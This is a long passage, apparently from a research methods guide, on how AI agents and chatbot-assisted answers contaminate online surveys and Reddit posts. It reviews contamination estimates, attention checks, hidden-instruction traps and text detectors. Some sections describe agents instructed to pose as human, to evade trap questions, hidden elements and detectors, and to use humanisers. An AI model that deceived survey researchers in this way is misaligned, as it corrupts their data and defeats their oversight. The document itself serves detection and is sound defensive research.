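In the previous section's hypothetical survey comparing heavy and light AI users, 20% of the heavy users' answers were machine-written. That looks high for an ordinary survey on a good platform, because the people who donated their histories were all regular ChatGPT users and AI appeared in about 1% of their submissions. It is more plausible for a survey that asks people to write several paragraphs about how a chatbot changed their thinking.

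### The argument over Westwood's warning

In his paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in late 2025, Westwood wrote that "we lack a precise metric of the scope of the problem" of agents taking surveys. As signs of its scale, he cited the 34% from Prolific and an estimate by the data quality firm Research Defender that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, though he noted that this figure was not specific to AI.

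In a February 2026 letter in PNAS, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues extended the warning to online behavioural experiments, in which participants complete short tasks while software records their response times. They suggested that bots might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets, because its response times had unusual patterns. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov reanalysed the data, compared them with results from a similar offline task, and concluded that the concern was unfounded.

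In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues agreed that their evidence was not enough to establish that there were bots in the data. But they stood by their warning, and showed on video that bots made by prompting alone could complete three typical kinds of task. This established that such bots were possible, as Westwood had done for surveys, but how many there are remained unknown.

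Westwood and Samuel Frederick answered the original letter in the same issue of PNAS, describing AI contamination as "real and substantial" in their title. They had audited a single platform, using typing speed and pasting to infer AI use. These signs mainly detect people who bring in text from elsewhere, so an estimate based on them is a better measure of AI-assisted answers than of answers from agents that work alone.

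On 27 February, Rothschild, Gordon and three other researchers submitted a letter to PNAS in reply, making three complaints. First, Westwood and the others had mixed up people who get help from AI, agents that a person sends to a single survey, and agents that stay in a panel. Second, Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of having used established countermeasures before measuring, so their rate was probably higher than a typical researcher would see after routine quality controls. Third, others could not reproduce the work, because Westwood had withheld code and the later reply did not provide its questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. PNAS rejected the letter on 22 May, and the researchers published it themselves.

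Gordon works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise it, as they declared. Both also co-wrote a 2025 paper by Veselovsky and colleagues on language model use in paid online tasks, which the letter cites as proof that countermeasures work. Rilla and colleagues cite the same paper for the opposite purpose, because up to 24% of workers still used a language model after the researchers asked them not to. Both readings are fair because countermeasures reduce AI use but can leave a good deal of it.

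The complaint about definitions is the strongest of the three, since the measured rates for survey agents and for AI-assisted answers differ so much. Gordon himself calls AI-assisted answers "relatively common" and the threat from fully autonomous agents "largely imagined". The complaint about reproducibility also applies to Prolific, as long as outsiders can't test its checker. Zhang and colleagues' October audit in PNAS is easier to check because they released their data and materials. They found low failure rates on some platforms and worrying ones on others.

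### Reddit posts

Almost all the evidence on forums comes from text detectors, which guess from the wording whether a machine wrote a text. For *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli collected every post and comment in 51 popular Reddit communities from January 2022 to December 2024. They ran a detector only on texts of at least 250 tokens (a little under 200 words), because detectors are unreliable on short texts. This left 9 million of the 38 million comments. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or higher.

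By this strict standard, machine-written comments were rare overall but more common in some communities and months. In July 2023 they made up 7.7% of the longer comments in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience. In r/politics they never exceeded 1.3%, and there were very few in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. As a group, communities for discussion and argument, which include r/changemyview, had the lowest rates. About 2% of active users wrote all of the flagged comments, so a researcher who doesn't limit the number of posts collected per account could pick up a lot of machine-written text from a few people.

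The highest peak, 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023, is doubtful. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out, and many of these were repetitive and lacked punctuation. La Cava and colleagues suggest that they came from earlier text generators. False positives seem at least as likely, because the detector flags text that a language model can easily predict, and repetitive text is easy to predict even when a person wrote it.

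The other figures are more likely to be too low. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate, so the choice of threshold affects the estimate as much as any real change on Reddit. La Cava and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, which used a different detector and estimated that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated.

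*LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, in The Decoder, reports a more recent count by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. For April to June 2026, Pangram classed 3% of Reddit posts between 50 and 250 words, and 13% of longer ones, as fully AI-generated. It classed 98% of replies as human-written. On LinkedIn, it classed 30% of the shorter posts and 41% of the longer ones as fully AI-generated.

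Pangram's data came from users of its browser extension who agreed to share what it scanned. The data therefore covers what these people saw while browsing, which may differ from what a researcher gets by downloading a whole forum. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, calls the figures a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to mute or block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but some people may have installed it because they were already seeing a lot of AI text. Spero puts the false positive rate at about one in 10,000. Even if the real rate were ten times that, false positives would make up only a small part of the 3%.

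The two studies found almost no machine-written posts in 2024 and 13% in 2026, but they used different detectors, thresholds and samples, so they can't show how much of the increase is real. In both, the rate depends heavily on the kind of post. Pangram's 13% figure is for the category that includes long, freestanding accounts of how a chatbot changed someone's life. Short replies in a discussion are much less likely to be machine-written. Some long posts may also be advertising. 404 Media notes that companies promote their products on Reddit because AI search tools often draw on it.

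### Choosing a source

Platforms that recruit and manage their own respondents are a better choice than marketplaces that resell other companies' respondents. Gordon and colleagues found that these direct panels gave better human data on nearly every measure and were the cheapest option once the cost of unusable responses was included. Prolific, a direct panel, paid for Gordon's study, but Zhang and colleagues also found the lowest failure rate there. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* ranks tasks that require a lot of writing as the most vulnerable, and studies that are supervised or verify identity as safer.

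For a mostly multiple-choice survey on a direct panel, 1% to 6% is a reasonable range to try for the machine-written part of p. Careless human answers add to that, and Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help. No single figure is reliable for long written answers, so researchers would do better to measure the rate in their own data.

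| Source of evidence | Rate | How the researchers got it | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey platforms other than Mechanical Turk (Gordon and colleagues) | Under 1% of about 4,800 responses | Check for automation in the browser | Prolific |
| Mechanical Turk (Gordon and colleagues) | About 16% of 400 responses | Same check | Prolific |
| Seven survey platforms (Zhang and colleagues) | 6% (Prolific) to 41% (Mechanical Turk) of responses | Failed any of five AI tests; 2.4% of people tested in person also failed | University researchers |
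| CloudResearch panels (CloudResearch) | Under 0.1% | Company's own monitoring for AI agents | CloudResearch |
| Prolific, open-ended questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero) | 34% of people, ever | Self-report | Academic researchers |
| Prolific, one open-ended question (Rilla and colleagues) | 45% of participants | Tracked copying and pasting | Max Planck Institute for Human Development |
| Research platform, regular ChatGPT users (Guntuku) | 1% of submissions; 68% of people, ever | Donated chat histories matched to submissions | Guntuku's research team |
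| 51 subreddits, 2022–24 (La Cava and colleagues) | Low overall; monthly peaks up to 8.5% of longer comments | Text detector with a strict threshold | EU and Italian public funds, Carlsberg Foundation |
| Reddit, April–June 2026 (The Decoder) | 3% of shorter posts, 13% of longer ones | Text detector on posts seen by users of a browser extension | Pangram |

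## Attention checks and trap questions

The easiest way to check a survey for false answers is to add a question the researcher already knows the answer to. Most of these questions are older than chatbots. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* describes attention and instruction checks as protection against people who are careless or have misunderstood, and notes that language models can reliably follow complex instructions. Researchers have since added questions designed to detect software, with mixed results.

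### What each type was built to catch

An instructed-answer question tells the respondent which option to choose. For example, one line in a long grid of opinions might read "Please select 'disagree' for this item". Such questions catch people who tick boxes without reading, though someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale will pass one time in five.

A comprehension question tests whether the respondent read and understood a text. Westwood used one that describes two programmes against a disease that scientists expect to kill 600 people. Under Program A, 400 people will die. Under Program B, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will. The respondent has to pick the programme whose effect is more certain, which is A. If the text is the experimental treatment, researchers call the question a manipulation check, because it shows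 whether participants noticed what the experiment varied.

Impossible claims are meant to catch people who say yes to everything. Besides asking about the Space Station and the invented platform Fizzypress, Mercer asked opt-in respondents whether they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which ceased to exist in 1920. He also asked whether they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built. Nine percent said they had received the payments, and 8% said they had served on the icebreaker.

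Some tasks are easy for AI but hard for people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, translating a text into Mandarin or writing a program in the old programming language FORTRAN. Researchers call these tasks "reverse shibboleths". A shibboleth is a word that only insiders can pronounce, but success at one of these tasks marks the respondent as an outsider, in this case an AI.

A researcher can directly ask whether the respondent is an AI or used one. Westwood did this by telling humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi.

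Software that reads a web page's code will find instructions that are hidden from people looking at the screen. For *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) hid a line beside the feedback box telling the respondent to mention mango as their favourite ice cream flavour, and they added an invisible tick box. A person would see neither, and so would have no reason to mention mango or tick the box.

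### What Westwood's agent passed

Westwood took 20 attention checks from four published papers, one of which was about detecting AI. They included instructions to give a particular answer, comprehension questions, a logic problem and requests to promise to pay attention. His agent answered each check 300 times, posing as a different invented person each time. It passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials, and all 10 errors were on two of the checks.

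The agent also did well on the other questions. It never endorsed an impossible claim, such as having visited the moon or been elected president. It declined 97.7% of the superhuman tasks. Its lowest rate was on the calculus problem, which it declined 88% of the time. Asked to type 17 or the digits of pi, it gave the answer meant for humans in every trial, as did most of the other models Westwood tried.

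A standard attention check can slightly increase the share of agents like this in a sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents are agents that all pass the check, and 10% of the humans fail it. Deleting everyone who fails removes 95 humans and no agents, so the agents' share rises from 5% to 5.5%. The deletion may still improve the data in another way, because some of those 95 people were probably careless.

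Westwood did find one possible sign that a respondent was an AI agent. His agent named 75% of the 50 state capitals correctly, which he considers unrealistically high for a typical person, though he had no human sample to compare it with. The agent scored 96% when playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% when playing someone who had not finished high school, so a researcher could not easily use a quiz to pick out individual agents.

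The experiment shows which checks an agent can pass when someone has set it up to avoid detection, but not how a typical user's agent behaves. Westwood also did not test hidden instructions.

### Agents that give themselves away

Many agents disclose that AI is being used. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two consumer browser agents, from Perplexity and Anthropic, completed a survey 63 times between them and reported using AI in 61 of those runs. Only nine runs involved a request to avoid detection, so this is mostly evidence about users who aren't trying to hide their AI use.

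Agents instructed to pose as human are much less likely to report using AI. Rilla and colleagues ran nine such agents through a survey 40 times each, and the agents reported using AI in only 20 of the 360 runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 16 of those 20.

People who use AI may be less likely to disclose it than the AI software itself. None of the Prolific participants in *A Penny for Your Prompts* admitted using AI, although copy-and-paste records suggested that 8% of one group of 50 had. On Mechanical Turk, 39% said they had used it. Some of them may have been clicking at random, in which case the question detected inattention, as an ordinary attention check does.

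Hidden elements caught more of the agents that were posing as human, but the results varied greatly by agent. The invisible tick box caught Rilla and colleagues' agents in 59% of runs, ranging from 3% for OpenAI's GPT Agent to 100% for an agent called Browser Use. In every run, the mango instruction caught the five agents that read only the page's code and missed the four that also looked at the page as an image. Five other hidden instructions together caught one run. Each was hidden in a different way or attached to a different question, so the experiment can't show why the mango instruction did so much better.

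Zhang and colleagues, whose platform audit supplied some of the contamination rates above, first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on a range of AI agents. They kept the tests that fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of ordinary commercial agents failed. Five tests qualified. Two were hidden instructions and one was a superhuman task in several parts. The other two, typing patterns and Google's reCAPTCHA, measure how respondents behave on the page instead of what they answer. The standard attention check, the impossible claims and the question about AI use did not qualify.

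The superhuman task did better here than in Westwood's experiment, perhaps because it had several parts or because the agents were different. But the published results are cumulative, starting with the typing-pattern test, which alone caught every ordinary commercial agent, so they do not show exactly how many agents the questions would have caught without that test.

An agent's chance of being caught depended most on whether its designer knew the tests. Outside experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all six. The expert who knew every test built the only agent that always escaped detection. A hidden instruction therefore loses much of its value when a researcher copies it word for word from a published paper. Hidden text can also wrongly flag blind people, because their screen readers may read it aloud.

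An open-ended attention check may detect people who paste in answers from a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 people did. That group more often named a relative, a friend or a performer.

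The same 46 suspected AI users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, which 67% of them answered correctly compared with 91% of the other participants, even though chatbots can easily answer such questions. They may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. But about 41 of the 46 were on Mechanical Turk and nearly all the other participants were on Prolific, so both comparisons partly reflect differences between the platforms.

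### Pew's test of three screens

Mercer's November 2024 survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents gives the best evidence of how screening affects a real dataset. He let everyone finish the survey, then tested three screens by comparing the results with and without the people each screen would have removed, reweighting the sample each time.

The first screen was the four impossible claims. Mercer flagged anyone who said yes to at least one.

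The second was Sentry, a commercial system from CloudResearch that screens people before they start a survey. It asks a few questions meant to catch people who agree with everything or answer carelessly, requires a written answer, and checks the respondent's device, location and browser. Of the people who failed, 70% had given a poor written answer.

For the third, Mercer asked respondents for their names and addresses and looked them up in a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered voters in the United States. Only 49% agreed, and he matched 73% of those. He counted everyone else as removed.

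He then looked at three signs of poor data: how many people said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, how many gave a written answer that was irrelevant, gibberish or probably written by AI, and how much the order of the options affected people's choices.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
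| Problematic written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average order effect, 13 questions | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Reported turnout (actual: about 77%) | 84% | 87% | 87% | 85% |
| Presidential vote (actual: Trump +2) | Tie | Harris +3 | Harris +6 | Harris +7 |

Trap questions and Sentry improved the data by about the same amount, but Sentry removed more than two and a half times as many people. Some of the improvement was inevitable, because removing people who say yes to impossible claims is bound to reduce yes-saying, and rejecting people for poor written answers, as Sentry does, is bound to improve the written answers. The order effect is a fairer comparison because neither screen selects on it directly, and on that measure the four trap questions did at least as well as Sentry. But the average order effect after the trap questions was still 3 points, which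 suggests that a fair number of people who weren't reading remained.

Matching to the voter file made the data worse. People who refused to give their name and address were better respondents than those who agreed. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Many who refused were probably protecting their privacy, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched, possibly using somebody else's identity. Matching did the most damage among people who said they were under 30, raising the share who said yes to 10 or more questions from 10% to 25%.

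All three screens moved the estimates of turnout and vote away from the truth, even the two that improved data quality. Mercer suspects that the turnout estimate rose because "I did not vote" was always the first option. Bogus respondents who picked options near the top would have lowered a figure that was otherwise too high, and screening removed them. Bogus respondents had also hidden the sample's lean towards Harris. Screening removes false answers but does not correct for who joined the panel, so a researcher who judged the screens only by how close the estimates came to the election result would have concluded that it was best not to screen at all.

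Mercer collected these answers almost a year before Perplexity publicly released its browser agent, so his comparison mainly concerns careless and dishonest people. Trap questions would not have removed Westwood's agent, and some of the impossible claims it rejected came from CloudResearch's enrolment questions. Nobody has repeated the comparison on a sample known to contain many survey agents.

### What hard checks cost

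Westwood warns that making the questions harder in response to better AI would filter out people with less education, people who are not native English speakers and people who don't enjoy puzzles. He did not measure the effect, but Zhang and colleagues found that more than 16% of the people they tested in person failed some of their 12 tests. In a sample of 980 people and 20 agents, a test with that failure rate would wrongly flag at least 157 people, even if it caught every agent.

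The education group that is flagged most can depend on the screening method. In Mercer's survey, Sentry flagged people with a high school education or less 13 points more often than college graduates. The trap questions flagged college graduates most often, 11 points more than people with some college education. It is impossible to tell how many of the flagged respondents were genuine, because a bogus respondent can claim any level of education.

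A hard attention check that screens out people with weak English would be a particular problem in a study of AI and belief. These people have good reason to let a chatbot polish answers that still report their own views. If chatbots affect them differently from other people, an estimate based on those who pass the check will not apply to them.

### Dropping people after the treatment

In an experiment, the timing of the check also matters. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but removing people who fail a check given after the treatment can undo this, because the treatment may have affected who failed.

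Suppose 2,000 people take part in an experiment on whether talking to a chatbot changes their opinion. Half are enthusiastic about AI and half are wary of it. At the start, 60% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the wary people agree with the statement being tested, and nothing in the experiment changes anyone's mind. Some participants talk to a chatbot, the rest read an article, and everyone then answers a question about what they were told. Half of the wary people given the chatbot ignore it and fail this attention check, as do half of the enthusiasts given the article, who find it dull.

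| | Chatbot group | Article group |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who pass | 500 | 250 |
| of whom agree (60%) | 300 | 150 |
| Wary people who pass | 250 | 500 |
| of whom agree (40%) | 100 | 200 |
| Agreement among those who pass | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Agreement among everyone | 50% | 50% |

If the researcher drops everyone who failed, the chatbot appears to raise agreement by 6.7 points, although it had no effect. The failure rate was 25% in both groups, so comparing the rates would not have revealed the problem. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that dropping people can bias the estimate even when failure rates are equal, because different kinds of people may fail in each group.

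Aronow and colleagues also repeated a published experiment on whether Americans would support a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory. The original researchers had dropped everyone who misremembered how much more effective nuclear weapons would be than conventional ones, and found that support rose steadily as the nuclear advantage grew. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone in, support was about as high with a moderate advantage as with a large one. Many of those who misremembered had read a moderate advantage as a large one, so dropping them removed part of the treatment's effect and made the original finding look weaker than it was.

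The error can be any size and in either direction, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, researchers had controlled for something the treatment might have affected or had dropped people based on such a factor. Researchers had dropped people in about a quarter of the 75 studies.

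Researchers could instead estimate the effect only for people who would have passed the check whichever group they were in. Aronow and colleagues derive the highest and lowest values that each group's average could take among these people. In the example above, those limits allow any effect from −40 to +60 points, a range too wide to be useful. With higher failure rates, there may be no limits beyond those of the answer scale.

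In this field, checks for AI use are especially risky when they come after the treatment. If ten minutes with a chatbot makes people more willing to ask it for help, more of the treated group will fail the check. Those who fail may also be the people whose views the chatbot changed most, and excluding them would then make the estimated effect too small.

Excluding people who fail a check given before the treatment avoids the bias that comes from excluding those who fail a later one, because the treatment can't have affected who fails. The result then applies only to the kind of people who pass. An early check may catch an agent that fills in the whole survey, but it can't catch a person who opens a chatbot only for the essay question at the end. If the researcher uses a later check to detect such people, they can report how many failed it in each group and keep everyone in the main analysis.

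### Which checks to use, and where

Several easy checks are better than one hard one. Zhang and colleagues' five tests together wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the people who took the survey in person. Before seeing the results, researchers should set the rules for removing participants. They should also write new hidden instructions for each study. In an experiment, they should remove participants only for failing a check that came before the treatment.

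| Type of check | Still catches | Mostly misses | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer | People who aren't reading; simple scripts | Survey agents | Before the treatment |
| Comprehension question | Careless people, possibly including some who use AI only for written answers | Survey agents | Before the treatment, about an unrelated text; if it is about the treatment, report the results but delete nobody |
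| Impossible claim | People who say yes to everything or click at random | Survey agents; careful liars | Early, among ordinary background questions; most useful when the belief being studied is rare |
| Task that is easy for AI but hard for people | Some commercial agents | Agents that decline such tasks | Before the treatment, with an easy way to say "I can't do this" |
| Direct question about AI | Consumer agents whose users aren't hiding them; honest users; some random clickers | People who lie; most agents posing as human | Once before the treatment to find agents, and again at the end to describe AI use without deleting anyone |
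| Hidden instruction or tick box | Many agents that read the page's code | Many agents that look at the page as an image; people who type in a chatbot's answer | Before the treatment, in several forms, after testing with a screen reader |

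## Detecting machine-written text

Text detectors work from the words people submitted, so researchers can run them even on finished surveys and forum posts, whereas trap questions only work if the researcher put them in the questionnaire. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, while others learn from examples what AI writing looks like.

### Measuring predictability

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one of the likelier ones. Predictability detectors use a language model to calculate the probability of each word in a finished text, given the words before it. Chatbots mostly produce words that a language model gives a high probability, while people use unlikely words more often.

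Suppose a model gives the four words of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.70. If the third word were rarer, with a probability of 0.01, the average would be −1.73. Researchers often convert this average into "perplexity" by dropping the minus sign and raising e to that power, which gives 2.0 for the first answer and 5.6 for the second. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it had two equally likely words to choose from. The detector flags a text if its perplexity is low enough.

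People write predictable sentences too, so newer detectors add a comparison. DetectGPT makes several altered versions of the text and checks whether the original is more probable than they are, which is usually the case if a model wrote it. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with a measure of how well the predictions of two related models match.

### Learning from examples

The other kind of detector is a classifier. Its developer collects texts by people and texts by AI models, labels them, and trains a model to tell them apart. The classifier then scores each new text and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Pangram, the commercial detector used for some of the Reddit figures above, is a classifier. Classifiers can pick up patterns of phrasing and structure that perplexity misses, but they may do badly on kinds of text missing from their training examples.

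Asking an ordinary chatbot whether a text is machine-written is not a reliable way to find out. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano, which flagged as machine-written 47% of a set of academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, years before ChatGPT.

### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written answer a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank human-written answers as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

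In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five university admissions officers judged whether essays were AI-written. Their AUROC was 0.70 when the verdicts of GPTZero, a commercial detector, were treated as correct.

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But a researcher has to pick one, and most thresholds are useless because they would flag a large share of real people. AUROC counts performance at those thresholds too, so a researcher learns more from the share of machine-written answers a detector catches at an acceptable false positive rate, such as 1% or 5%. In one of the surveys below, the detector with the higher AUROC did worse by this measure.

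### Six detectors on real survey questions

The best test of detectors on survey answers is ASURRE, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in September 2026. They used three surveys from before 2020 to be certain that people had written the original answers. The respondents were PhD students answering questions about their experiences, academics about their social media use, and technology workers about mental health. The researchers then produced AI versions of the answers in three ways.

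For revised answers, a model polished what a respondent had written. For fully generated answers, the model received only the question, as if someone had pasted it into a chatbot. For the agents, a model first read all of one real respondent's answers and wrote a profile covering that person's mood, level of English, main themes and usual answer length. A new session of the model then filled in the whole survey using only the profile, and a final step removed typical AI phrasing.

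Wang and colleagues tried six detectors: four that measure predictability, a classifier called RADAR, and a language model that they asked to judge the text. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.93 on fully generated answers, but only 0.55 to 0.74 on revised answers. On the agents' answers, most detectors were close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.65. RADAR scored as low as 0.25 on fully generated answers, perhaps because its training texts were unlike short survey answers.

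This is less discouraging for a study of belief than it sounds. Fully generated answers are the least likely to report a person's own view, and people who paste in answers seem to be much more common than agents. Missing a revised answer does little harm if the revision kept the respondent's meaning. The agents were also unusually hard to detect, because each had a description of a real person who had taken the same survey, while a typical survey agent would have to invent such a description.

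### Comparing all of a respondent's answers

A single answer from one of these agents often looks human, but an agent's full set of answers is more regular than a person's. In the PhD survey, the typical person's shortest answer was two words and the typical agent's was six, and people's answers varied about twice as much in length. In the mental health survey, the typical person answered two of the ten open questions, while the typical agent answered all ten.

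Wang and colleagues built a detector, SPABD, that uses four such signs: how many questions the respondent answered, the length of their shortest answer, how much their answers vary in length, and how closely the answers match the questions in meaning. It compares each respondent with at least five others the researcher knows are human.

Suppose the shortest answers of the five known humans are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 words long. The median is 2 words, and the median distance from it is 1 word. A respondent whose shortest answer is 6 words long scores (6 − 2) / 1 = 4 on this sign. SPABD does the same for the other three signs, counting differences in the direction typical of AI as positive. The respondent's overall score is the highest of the four, so an agent that hides one sign can still get a high overall score from another.

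SPABD had an average AUROC of 0.75 on agents, compared with 0.61 for the older detectors. This comparison favored the older detectors, because the 0.61 comes from choosing the best of the six separately for each survey and type of agent. At a 5% false positive rate, SPABD caught 45% of agents in the mental health survey and 28% in the PhD survey. But in the social media survey it caught only 10.5%, while the best older detectors caught 15.3%, even though SPABD's AUROC there was higher (0.69 against 0.61).

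Agents can also hide the signs that their text is machine-written. When Wang and colleagues had their agents skip some questions and limit the length of their answers, SPABD's average AUROC fell to 0.66. SPABD also needs several open-ended questions, and using only half of them reduced the AUROC by about the same amount.

The known humans have to come from the same survey, because using people from a different one reduced the AUROC to 0.65. Five known humans work nearly as well as 100, which raised the AUROC only to 0.79. A researcher could get them by supervising a few people as they fill in the questionnaire. If one of the five were an AI, the AUROC would fall only slightly, to 0.73.

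### How many flagged respondents are real

The imaginary survey in the first section used SPABD's results at a 5% false positive rate, and most of the flagged respondents were real people. The table shows how the share of flagged respondents who are real changes with the number of agents, assuming SPABD always catches 27.7% of the agents.

| Agents among 1,000 respondents | Agents flagged | Humans flagged | Agents as a share of everyone flagged |
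|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 50 | 5% |
| 50 | 14 | 48 | 23% |
| 100 | 28 | 45 | 38% |
| 300 | 83 | 35 | 70% |

Most flagged respondents are agents only if agents make up more than about 15% of the sample. On the better survey platforms, agents seem to make up 1% of respondents or less, and at 1% a researcher who deleted everyone flagged would remove about 18 real people for every agent. Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which respondents to examine by hand, rather than to exclude people or refuse to pay them. Even then, when 5% of respondents were agents, only about three of the ten highest-scoring respondents were agents.

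False positives also add up when a researcher runs a detector on each answer separately. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human answers and each person gives ten, it could flag nearly 10% of people at least once. Fewer people would be flagged if the errors were concentrated in the same people, but those people would then be repeatedly excluded from studies.

### Commercial detectors

None of the detectors in ASURRE was commercial, and the leading commercial detectors make far fewer errors on longer texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them with an open-source classifier. All three wrongly flagged less than 1% of human text, according to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. GPTZero missed up to 2% of AI text and Pangram 2% to 4%, while Originality.ai missed 10% to 40%, depending on which model wrote it.

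*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common, while an open detector flagged 1,593. Pangram flagged none of those 1,593 pages, which suggests that they were false positives.

The research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products on 495 passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19, The Decoder reports. A detector that flagged none of the 495 passages could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.6%. All three missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text, but they missed much more when the model had samples of an author's writing to imitate. The agents in ASURRE did something similar, so their text would probably also be harder for commercial detectors to identify.

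An easier way to beat a detector is to use a humaniser, software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. After Karr and colleagues ran AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a humaniser, Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4% of them. The researchers tried only one humaniser, with one group of settings, so others may work less well.

Some survey answers are also too short for a detector to assess. When de Souza Santos and colleagues ran a commercial detector on one of their software engineering surveys, it could not process 47 of the 81 responses for this reason. In another of their surveys, the detector disagreed with human readers. It gave an AI probability of 0% to 10 responses that the readers had found suspicious, and it flagged 10 that they had accepted. Nobody knows whether the detector or the readers were right about these responses.

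A researcher can measure the false positive rate by running the detector on old answers to similar questions. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used surveys from before 2022 in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, and Isley and colleagues used admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Both Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. Isley and colleagues found that counting mixed texts as AI-written produced many more false positives than counting only those labelled "AI".

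### Who gets wrongly flagged

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang and colleagues (2023), who ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers taking the TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that the essays every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity, probably because the writers had a limited range of expressions. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%, so the detectors were more likely to accept the essays after AI had edited them. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, cautions that these results may not apply to current detectors.

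The best current detectors seem to have largely fixed the bias against non-native English writers, at least on long texts. Isley and colleagues checked essays that applicants to an American master's programme had submitted before ChatGPT was released. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. But these essays were 250 to 500 words long. Turnitin, which sells a detector, has reported that non-native writers get more false positives on texts under 300 words, and most survey answers are much shorter than that.

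Free detectors are still unreliable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with the highest partly due to using the same unadjusted threshold for every detector. A low false positive rate isn't enough to recommend a detector. Binoculars wrongly flagged almost none of these manuscripts, but in ASURRE it was mediocre even at detecting fully generated answers.

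Park and colleagues also compared each human-written manuscript before and after a human editor corrected it. The editing raised one detector's false positive rate by 7 percentage points and lowered another's by 9. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the data.

Autistic people have also reported being falsely accused of using AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from communities for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general communities. After the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small, at 4 or 5 posts per 1,000.

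OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current products. Some people in each group probably belonged in the other, which would tend to hide a real difference. Some of the newer posts may also have been machine-written. Wang and colleagues looked for a similar bias in SPABD and found that, in their largest survey, it flagged 0.6% of non-native speakers and 2.4% of native speakers.

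### When two detectors disagree

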